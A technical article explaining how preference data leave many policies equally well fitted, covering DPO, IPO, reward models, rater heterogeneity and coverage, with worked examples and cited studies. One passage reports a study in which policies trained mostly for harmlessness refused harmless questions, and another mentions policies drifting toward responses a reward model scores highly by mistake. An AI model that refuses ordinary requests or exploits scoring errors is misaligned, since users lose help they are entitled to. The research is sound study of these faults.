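# Many policies fit the same preference data: how training chooses among them

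## Preference training and underspecification

In preference training, developers train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, to make its responses more like the marked ones. A finite set of pairs can't cover every prompt that people may later type, so many different models fit the pairs about equally well but behave differently on everything else. Which of these models training produces depends on the starting model, the exact objective, the mixture of data, and even the random order of the examples.

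Two small public reward models, which are trained on such pairs to score any response, give an example. The same developer built one on Google's Gemma 2 2B and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They reach 88.4 and 90.9, respectively, on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two unfamiliar responses higher, according to the developer's table on Hugging Face's *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* page. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave both models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Variants of "love" scored highest in the Gemma-based model, and variants of "freedom" scored highest in the Llama-based one.

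This example is not a clean experiment. The scores are close but not equal (most of the gap comes from the test's hard chat comparisons), the starting models differ in size as well as maker, and the developer's earlier rounds of preference data may not have matched exactly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later trained their own pairs of reward models with the data and settings fixed, and again found the difference between the two families.

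### The training pipeline

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. We can then treat the model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

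Developers next collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Human raters or, in many open projects, other language models choose the preferred response. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, that the preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong. Developers try to collect pairs written by a recent version of the model they are training, because models write differently and comparisons between another model's responses carry over less well.

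A reward model $r$ turns a prompt and a response into a number. To train it, developers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater shown prompt $x$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula puts all raters on one scale and treats their disagreements as noise, but two groups of raters may want different things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts this treatment as a pretence in some settings.

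Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

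Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight on this divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

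The objective has an exact solution, which shows where the starting model comes in:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. When responses to the same prompt get equal rewards, ideal training preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities for them. For example, if the reference policy makes one response three times as probable as another with the same reward, it is still three times as probable after training.

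One can also invert the solution to get a reward from a policy. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, that reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the pairs. It uses no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new responses during training.

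### Many fits, one held-out score

The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test, which measures performance on examples randomly set aside before training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on that test. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently off-distribution, meaning on inputs unlike the training data, because the held-out score, the pipeline's only measure of them, doesn't show which will carry over well.

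The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. Infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate $b-1/T$, where $b$ is the rate of transmission and $T$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not $b$ and $T$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 a day both with $b=0.5$ and $T=5$ and with $b=0.4$ and $T=10$. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 23% of the population infected at once and the second about 40%. In the simulation that D'Amour and colleagues ran, equally good fits gave peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting guess for $T$ determined which fit the procedure returned.

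Underspecification is a different problem from overfitting and is harder to catch, because the models an underspecified pipeline returns do well on held-out examples. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones.

Misspecification is a different problem, in which the data do determine what the model learns, but what it learns is wrong. Lambert lists familiar ways this happens with preference data, such as raters favouring long answers or answers that flatter them. If raters reliably choose the longer response, a model that fits their choices well will write at length, whatever the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a medical parallel, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the best-scoring classifier had to use them.

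Retraining helps to distinguish faulty labels from underspecification. A fault in the labels should affect every run, while underspecification can make behaviour differ between runs. However, consistent behaviour does not rule out underspecification. Every training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and a strong bias can lead every run to the same answer on a question the data does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between seeds as a low estimate of how underspecified a pipeline is.

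### Stress tests

Researchers use stress tests to find differences that don't appear in held-out scores. A stress test is an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe one behaviour. Some stress tests change the whole test set in a known way. Others break the results down by subgroup, or alter a single detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, fifty times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed. On held-out photographs the fifty models averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, too small a difference to justify choosing one over another. The models were also tested on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with artificial damage. On heavily pixelated images average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation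 rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The wider spread points to underspecification, whereas the lower average shows only that pixelated images are harder to classify. Accuracy on clean images did not predict which models would do better on the pixelated ones. The effect varied by type of damage (for changed brightness the standard deviation was just 0.3 points), but it also appeared across thirty fine-tuning runs of a larger classifier with far more pretraining.

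Their subgroup results are weaker. Ten retrainings of a skin-condition classifier differed more on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for most of that. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type, which had 798 images.

The language experiment is closer to the case of preference training, because it varies pretraining and later training separately. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from different seeds, and fine-tuned each of the five twenty times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All hundred models did this about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The difference between the two similarity ratings gives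 a gender gap for each profession. The correlation between these gaps and the actual share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of system, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

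Held-out accuracy was only weakly correlated with the gender measure, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second. A model could evidently perform the task without relying on the stereotype, but nothing in the pipeline determined whether it would. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy also tended to resemble one another, so part of the difference between models arose before fine-tuning.

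BERT is tiny by present standards and does not hold conversations, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar, weaker effect in instruction-tuned models. It compares models fine-tuned on identical data with three seeds and finds that their scores for human-like cognitive biases vary somewhat more than their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaging over the seeds recovers a fairly stable pattern. The one-detail-at-a-time test can be applied to reward models by rewording a response without changing its meaning, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) documents rewordings that reverse which of two responses scores higher.

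### How much is left open

D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification exists but don't measure its size. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) propose a measure in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Within a class of models $\mathcal{H}$, such as all settings of one network's weights, they consider the largest subset $\mathcal{H}'$ in which every model has low error on both the training and validation data, and any two models make different predictions on off-distribution inputs. The degree of underspecification is the share of the class that this subset occupies, $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')/\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})$.

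The last condition is too strict if read literally. Teney and colleagues define it for yes-or-no classifiers and require any two of them to disagree on nearly every off-distribution input, but three such classifiers cannot all disagree with one another about the same input. Their working method is looser and more useful. They train several models at once, penalize them whenever two respond to the same input features, and use the number of accurate models this produces to gauge how much the data leave undetermined.

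Their running example is a set of photographs in which birds always appear against natural backgrounds. A classifier can succeed by recognizing either the bird or the trees. Testing it on a picture of a bird in a street would show which it uses, but testing it on held-out photographs from the same set would not. The data doesn't establish that the label refers to the animal, so someone has to supply that fact. For the same reason, validation data from the same source can't, without further assumptions, identify the model that will do best elsewhere.

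Other researchers study near-optimal models under the names "Rashomon set" and "predictive multiplicity"; *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) is a current example. Teney and colleagues point out that those notions usually concern disagreement on familiar data, whereas their own concerns disagreement on unfamiliar data. Unfamiliar data is the relevant kind for a model that users will ask about anything.

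### A policy makes its own test data

A policy in reinforcement learning writes the responses that the reward model scores, so updating the policy changes the reward model's inputs, whereas training an image classifier does not change the photographs it is given. At first the responses resemble those in the preference pairs, and the reward model's scores are about as good as its held-out accuracy suggests. Each update then makes high-scoring responses more common, both those that are good and those that the reward model scores highly by mistake. After enough updates the policy produces text unlike anything the raters compared, even if the prompts have stayed the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a second layer of generalization: developers collect feedback under one distribution of responses, and the optimized policy defines another. The KL penalty slows the drift,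 but stops it only if $\beta$ is so large that the policy hardly learns.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own reward model. When harmlessness gets most of the weight, the policies refuse harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gives those refusals high scores, but a second one, kept out of training, marks them down. The fault came to light because training had produced these unnecessary refusals. It does not arise on a different dataset, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is right. The result does not show whether the original comparisons taught the first reward model to favour such refusals or merely failed to rule them out, so it may involve misspecification as well as underspecification.

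Held-out accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for a reward model than for a classifier, and experiments with several reward models trained from different seeds support this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports that reward models generalize well when their training comparisons connect to the responses they will later score and the gaps in reward are large. Of the datasets tested, the one with the best coverage of those responses did not produce the most accurate model, because another had much larger gaps.

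DPO avoids the loop of writing and scoring, but it also changes behaviour far from its data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) followed three open models through their training stages and compared the probability each gave to the brand that language models generally recommend (Brooks, for running shoes) with the probability it gave to the brand they name first (Nike). DPO raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. A search for relevant requests in 260,000 of the preference pairs behind one of these models found the recommended brand in the preferred answer three times and in the rejected answer once. Parikh suspects that the models that judged the pairs passed on their taste indirectly, and found partial support for this in one of the three models. The pairs did not compare shoe brands, and it can be proved, independently of this case, that comparisons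 leave such questions open.

### What studies measure as values

Researchers on this subject refer to a model's values, but they measure behaviour, such as which words a reward model scores highest, which survey answers a policy gives, and which requests it refuses. These measurements do not require the model to hold beliefs or care about anything.

Studies measure models' preferences in very different ways. Christian, Thompson and colleagues take lists of words that psychologists have sorted into categories, such as individual achievement and bonds with other people, and record where each word ranks among a reward model's one-word answers to 54 versions of a question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) computes how far a model's answers agree with Democratic ones, and repeats the training with three seeds because the seed alone can change the score. *Multiple latent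 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose between every two items in a set, shows each pair in both orders and rewords the question. It finds that several rankings together predict the choices better than one does, which is a problem for any study that sums up a model's preferences in a single list.

Short answers are the most common weakness. They make exhaustive scoring possible, but a one-word reply may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a long conversation on the same theme, and Parikh grants that measures on short prompts can fail to predict realistic use. Results also depend on how answers are measured. In one of Parikh's three models, the probabilities of brand names shift during DPO, but the brands in its generated answers shift only during the reinforcement learning that follows. A study using only one of these measures would therefore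 attribute the shift to a different stage than a study using the other.

Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model affected the outcome more than the phrasing of the prompt. This is some reassurance for those who worry about the effect of question wording. Parikh found that asking a model to recommend a brand, and then to pick one, gives a different consensus from asking it to name one in 26 of 42 product categories. This doesn't contradict the first finding, because those are different questions, which a person might also answer differently. Comparing models on identical questions is therefore more reliable than treating any single model's score as a description of what it values.

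## What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose raters compare two responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$, and choose $a$ three times out of four. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score of $a$ must exceed the score of $b$ by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The comparisons determine only this difference, so the two scores could be 1.10 and 0, or 101.10 and 100. A third response that nobody compared with anything could have any score. If $a$ had won every comparison, there would be no best-fitting difference, since a larger one would always fit better. And if the raters want different things, 75% is an average over several groups, and a difference of 1.10 may not describe any of them.

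The shared constant (100 in this case) does not affect the trained policy, but the score of c, the size of an unbeaten response's lead and the mixture of raters all do. The comparisons don't determine these three, so something else has to.

### A constant for each prompt

Adding the same number $k$ to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so raters' choices can't reveal it. It doesn't change the policy either. In the exact solution of the training objective, $\exp((r+k)/\beta)$ equals $\exp(r/\beta)$ times $\exp(k/\beta)$, and the same factor appears in $Z(x)$ and cancels. The constant can mislead only someone who compares raw scores across prompts, for example to find which questions a model answers badly, because an answer that scores 4 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

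*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to decide when such freedom matters. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. The method is to work out which reward functions the data leave indistinguishable, and which differences between reward functions don't matter for the application. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome. Ambiguity about the constant is harmless in this sense when the aim is to train a policy.

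Skalse and colleagues analyze agents that collect reward step by step. Comparisons between whole sequences of steps don't constrain the reward for steps that no sequence can reach. If the learned reward is later used where very different situations arise, its values there depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. They also prove that small changes to how the environment responds to actions can leave the reward almost unconstrained. This second result matters little for plain text generation, where adding a token to a text has the same effect in training and in use, so the problem for a language model is the reward for responses that no rater saw.

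### A response nobody compared

Let the reference policy give a, b and c the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Raters choose a over b in 75% of comparisons, nobody compares c, and DPO trains the policy with $\beta=1$. Because a and b start out equally probable, the reference terms cancel and the average DPO loss is

$$L=-0.75\log\sigma(z)-0.25\log\sigma(-z),\qquad z=\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-0.75$, which is zero when $z=\log 3$, where a is three times as probable as b. The loss doesn't constrain the probability of c, which is whatever a and b leave over. Every policy of the form $(3q,\,q,\,1-4q)$, with $q$ between 0 and 0.25, therefore reaches the same minimum.

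These policies disagree sharply about c. DPO's formula for the implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, turns each one into a prediction of how often c would beat a if somebody asked:

| Policy (a, b, c) | Implied chance that c beats a |
|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 40% |
| (0.15, 0.05, 0.80) | 91% |
| (0.7425, 0.2475, 0.01) | 3% |

Training still returns one policy, and for a simple model we can work out which. The model has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Training starts at the reference, so the initial logits of a, b and c are $\log 0.4$, $\log 0.4$ and $\log 0.2$. The loss depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b, so each step of gradient descent raises a's logit, lowers b's by the same amount, and leaves c's unchanged. Training stops when the difference reaches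 $\log 3$, after a's logit has risen by $\tfrac12\log 3$ and b's has fallen by the same amount. The exponentials are then $0.4\sqrt3\approx0.693$, $0.4/\sqrt3\approx0.231$ and $0.2$, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.617, 0.206, 0.178).

Although the logit of c didn't change, c loses some probability because a gained more probability than b lost. The implied reward of c is exactly halfway between those of a and b. That value comes entirely from the starting point and the algorithm, not from any opinion a rater expressed.

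Gradient descent from the reference does not find the fitting policy closest to the reference. Of all the policies with the 3-to-1 ratio, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference is about (0.584, 0.195, 0.222). Both methods are reasonable ways to choose among the fitting policies, but minimizing the divergence makes c more probable than it was in the reference, while gradient descent makes it less probable.

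### Why shared weights move it anyway

A neural network computes every response's logit from the same weights, so a change that favours a over b also affects c. For a small step, the change in c's logit is proportional to $g_c\cdot(g_a-g_b)$, where $g$ is the gradient of a response's logit with respect to the weights. If c is more like a than like b in the respects the network uses, this product is positive and c's logit rises. In the table of separate logits, this product is always zero. If c's logit moved exactly with a's, training would end at (0.545, 0.182, 0.273), and if it moved with b's, at (0.667, 0.222, 0.111). Both results have the same 3-to-1 ratio of a to b and the same loss as before.

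Training on comparisons can change the probability of a response that nobody compared more than the probabilities of those in the data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe three responses using two shared features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The three responses start with equal probabilities. Suppose raters prefer the second response to the first by 3 to 1. To fit that preference, the model has to put more weight on the second feature, which is highest in the third response. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities end at 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The preferred response falls from 33% to 23%, and the third, which no rater saw, rises to 69%.

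Song and colleagues use the example to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which had puzzled other researchers. They see this as an advantage when the best response is missing from the data, since the model can still learn to favor it. That is right if the features track what the raters wanted. But if, say, the third response is the longest and raters preferred the second for its accuracy, the same arithmetic makes the model wordy. Shared weights remove the freedom that comparisons leave by adding an assumption about which responses are alike, which comes from the network and its earlier training. This is presumably how DPO could shift Parikh's running-shoe brands when hardly any of the pairs mentioned them.

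Preference datasets for language models leave most possible responses untested. They commonly record just two responses to each prompt (*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, 2024), while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the losses of DPO and a related method control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not each probability, so the best policy is almost never unique.

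More comparisons would help only if they connected c to a or b. If raters compared c with b and chose each half the time, c and b would have equal rewards, and the policy would have to be (0.667, 0.222, 0.111). Raters would not need to compare c with a, because under the Bradley-Terry model the other two comparisons determine that preference.

### The objection from DPO's one-to-one map

The derivation of DPO seems to contradict this. It pairs each reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, with exactly one best policy, and each policy with exactly one such reward function. If the raters' choices come from a definite reward, there should be only one policy for DPO to find.

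The one-to-one pairing of reward functions with policies is correct, but it doesn't determine which pair training selects. Each of the three policies in the table has its own reward function, and all three reward functions fit the comparisons perfectly. Because the map is one-to-one, a set of equally good reward functions corresponds to an equally large set of policies. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same best policy as training a reward model and then optimizing it, provided that a best-fitting reward exists, even if the raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons therefore leave the same set of policies open under both methods.

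Song and colleagues answer the objection in more detail. They argue that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning on the raters' true reward only if the implied reward is right for every prompt and every response. Supervised learning can at best make it right on average over responses like those in the data. In their example, there are three possible responses. The reference policy gives the third zero probability, and the DPO policy's implied rewards for the other two are slightly too low. Probabilities must sum to one, so the third response gets whatever probability the other two lose. If both rewards are too low by 0.01, that is about 1% when $\beta=1$ and about 10% when $\beta=0.1$. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the policy can produce a response that the reference never would, and the policy gets the worst possible value on the objective that DPO was supposed to optimize.

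Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so the infinity is an idealization, but the leak still occurs. DPO applies its KL penalty only through the responses in the pairs, whereas reinforcement learning applies it to whatever responses the policy generates.

Reinforcement learning therefore has some protection if the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues show that scores between $-R$ and $R$ keep the KL divergence below $2R/\beta$. In the worked example, limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 rules out the extreme policies but still allows c any probability from about 5% to 48%. When $\beta$ is small, the bound constrains the policy very little.

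They also test a fix that adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabeled responses that the policy generates. In the worked example, a very weak penalty would select the policy nearest the reference, (0.584, 0.195, 0.222). On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the added penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three seeds. Staying near the reference looks like a good default here, but it preserves whatever the starting model already did.

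### A response that always wins

A 75% preference is more informative than a 100% preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if evaluators choose option a over option b 75% of the time, a's reward is 1.10 higher than b's, whereas if they always choose a, we can infer only that a is better. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons determine the reward more narrowly than noiseless ones, because how often evaluators make mistakes indicates how close the two options' rewards are. The result requires unlimited data and mistakes that exactly follow the assumed formula.

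When a always beats b in the data, the loss keeps falling as a's lead grows and never reaches a minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the limiting policy gives b zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. This can happen even when raters are not truly unanimous. If the true preference for a is 80%, three comparisons will all favour a about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51). If a dataset has only one labelled pair per prompt, every preference in it is unanimous.

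The length of training determines the result. In the earlier table of logits, if a now wins every comparison, the ratio of a to b grows roughly in proportion to training time. With time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the ratio reaches 3 at about 1.5, 99 at about 51 and 999 at about 500. By then, c has fallen from 20% to 1.6% without taking part in any comparison. Two developers who used the same data and the same $\beta$ but different training lengths would have quite different policies.

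Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with three responses. Each pair was compared once, and one response beat both of the others. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting with ten seeds. DPO put nearly all the probability on the winner at every KL strength they tried, and the results barely differed between seeds. This consistency would have suggested that the data determined the result, but the comparisons gave only the order of the responses, not how strongly one was preferred to another.

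Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), aims for a fixed lead instead of an ever larger one. For each pair, it pushes the policy's log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response to exceed the reference's log-ratio by $1/(2\beta)$. If two responses start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, the winner ends with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 62% when $\beta=1$ and close to 50% when $\beta$ is large. So $\beta$ again limits how far the policy moves from the reference. But the developer now sets the size of the lead by choosing $\beta$, and IPO still doesn't determine the probability of a response outside the data. An appendix to the same paper gives an example with three responses, one of which appears in no comparison, and finds infinitely many policies that minimize the IPO loss.

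Training a separate reward model tends to hide the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores from reaching the infinite values that would fit the data best. They think this underfitting is crucial for keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this unintended constraint.

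Preference data don't determine when a developer should stop DPO, and the usual test, stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, is a poor guide. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) checked this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Response quality, measured by how often an automatic evaluator preferred the responses to the initial model's, rose for a few passes over the data and then fell. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was worse than the best available, and higher losses often went with better responses.

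### Raters who want different things

So far all the raters have shared one reward function, but populations with different rewards can produce the same preference data. Suppose everybody in one population prefers a to b by 1.10 points, while in a second population 80% of people prefer a by 2.71 points and 20% prefer b by 12 points. Both populations choose a in 75% of comparisons, so they can't be distinguished by any number of labels that don't identify the rater. Yet the average reward for a is 1.10 points higher than for b in the first population and 0.23 points lower in the second. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the best policy for the average reward therefore makes a three times as probable as b for the first population, and b about 1.3 times as probable as a for the second.

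A preference of 12 points is extreme, but the labels could hardly distinguish it from a preference of 6, because a rater with either would choose b more than 99.7% of the time. With 6 points, though, the average would again favour a, by almost a full point.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this is a general limit. If there are at least two types of rater, nobody can learn from anonymous comparisons even which response has the higher average reward. What DPO learns instead, with plentiful data, is an order by Borda count, which here means a response's chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. (More exactly, this is the order of the ratios between the trained and the reference probabilities.)

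The Borda count favours compromise options. In one example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium summaries first because they narrowly win against either.

The response DPO ranks highest also depends on which responses the developers sampled. In another example, with two equally common types of rater, the top response changes when a third response goes from 2% to 4% of the sample. More data doesn't help, because the sampling is part of what the method computes. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. They found that changing the sampling could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

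With IPO, the optimal policy depends on how responses are sampled for comparison, even if all raters agree. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling of alternatives and the reference policy, for cases where every response has some chance of being sampled. Comparing every response therefore removes one source of ambiguity, but the result still depends on how the developer samples.

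Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of people's rewards give an objective that is the same for every reward function that fits the data. They choose equal weights, which give the average reward, as the natural case, and say the choice is as much a social question as a technical one. Someone who doubts that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences might well prefer the Borda count, despite its compromises. A ranking that changes with the sampling would be harder to defend.

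Knowing who gave which label helps recover the average preference. If several equally common types of rater all judge the same pair, one can keep only the unanimous verdicts. For each type, the odds of choosing a are $e^{d}$, where $d$ is that type's lead for a. The odds that all choose a rather than all choosing b are therefore $e$ to the power of the summed leads, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives their average lead for a. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that learns the best policy directly from the pairs in this way must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding these pairs but takes more computation.

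The gain in practice was modest. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations relabelled by three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implied reward agreed on 67.4%. Unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The choice between a reward model and DPO affected agreement about five times as much as the switch from anonymous to unanimous labels. Simulated raters who care only about length are an easy case, and real disagreements may be harder to sort into types.

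### Coverage, and distrust of what is untested

If the trouble is responses that the comparisons don't reach, one can ask how much they have to reach. Researchers call this coverage. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the data to cover every response that any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning with bounded rewards needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Barla and colleagues want something weaker still, a method that does well whenever the data cover one good policy. For a single prompt, they measure coverage of a policy $\pi$ by

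$$C(\pi)=\sum_{y}\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ enters a comparison when someone samples a response for the dataset. A low value means good coverage, and a policy that uses a response absent from the data has an infinite one.

The test case is a three-armed bandit, a problem with three options whose rewards the algorithm has to learn. The middle option is best, with an average reward of 1.5 against 1 for the others. It makes up 93% of the sampled responses, and the others make up 4% and 3%. The coverage value is 1.08 for a policy that always picks the best option and 33 for one that always picks the rarest. The data therefore contain plenty of examples for recognizing a good policy but few for ruling out a bad one. DPO needs enough examples to do both, because a few lucky wins can make a rare option look best.

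In the harder version of the test, the reference policy puts 99.95% of its probability on one of the bad options. DPO again did poorly, as did $\chi^2$PO, an earlier method that more heavily penalizes responses the reference policy rarely gives. That penalty is sensible if the reference resembles the source of the data, but here it counted against the best option, which was also the most thoroughly tested. The new method found the right option once it had enough data. This setting is severe for DPO because $\beta$ was only 0.001. At that strength, an estimated reward lead of 0.0083 cancels the reference's odds of 4,000 to 1, so the KL penalty gave practically no protection and the outcome depended on errors in the estimated rewards.

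The new method, PEPO, is pessimistic, meaning it treats uncertain rewards as low. It splits the preference pairs into subsets and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each, using a version of the DPO loss that yields smaller reward differences from the same preferences. To generate a response, it puts the resulting policies' scores on a common scale, takes the lowest probability any of them gives, and renormalizes. A response that looks good in only one subset therefore gets little probability.

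On the same general chat data, in an automatic evaluation, PEPO's responses beat those of the initial model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model, against 70.7% for $\chi^2$PO and 69.7% for DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure is from the method's best stopping point. With longer training, PEPO's results levelled off while DPO's fell, so the choice of stopping point mattered less for PEPO. However, the proof behind PEPO covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and the method produces a rule for combining several policies, which developers can't train further as they could a single model.

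Disagreement between policies trained on different subsets also shows only part of what the data leave open. In the worked example, with separate logits, policies trained on different subsets would give slightly different ratios of a to b, but c's logit would stay at its reference value. The policies would nearly agree about c even though the data contain no evidence about it. With shared weights they would disagree more, since different pairs change c's logit in different ways, but comparing them would still not reveal a bias common to all of them.

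Developers can also extend coverage by collecting comparisons between responses that the current policy writes. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares such pairs with a fixed public set, using the same automatic scorer to label both. Llama-3's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with the fixed set. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the fixed set. But after one round on the fixed set, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more of the fixed set. The small model Phi-2 got slightly worse when it started with its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety first and quality later. A weak model may not write the responses worth learning about, so which comparisons are useful depends on the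 starting model.

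## Reward models that agree on test data and disagree on new text

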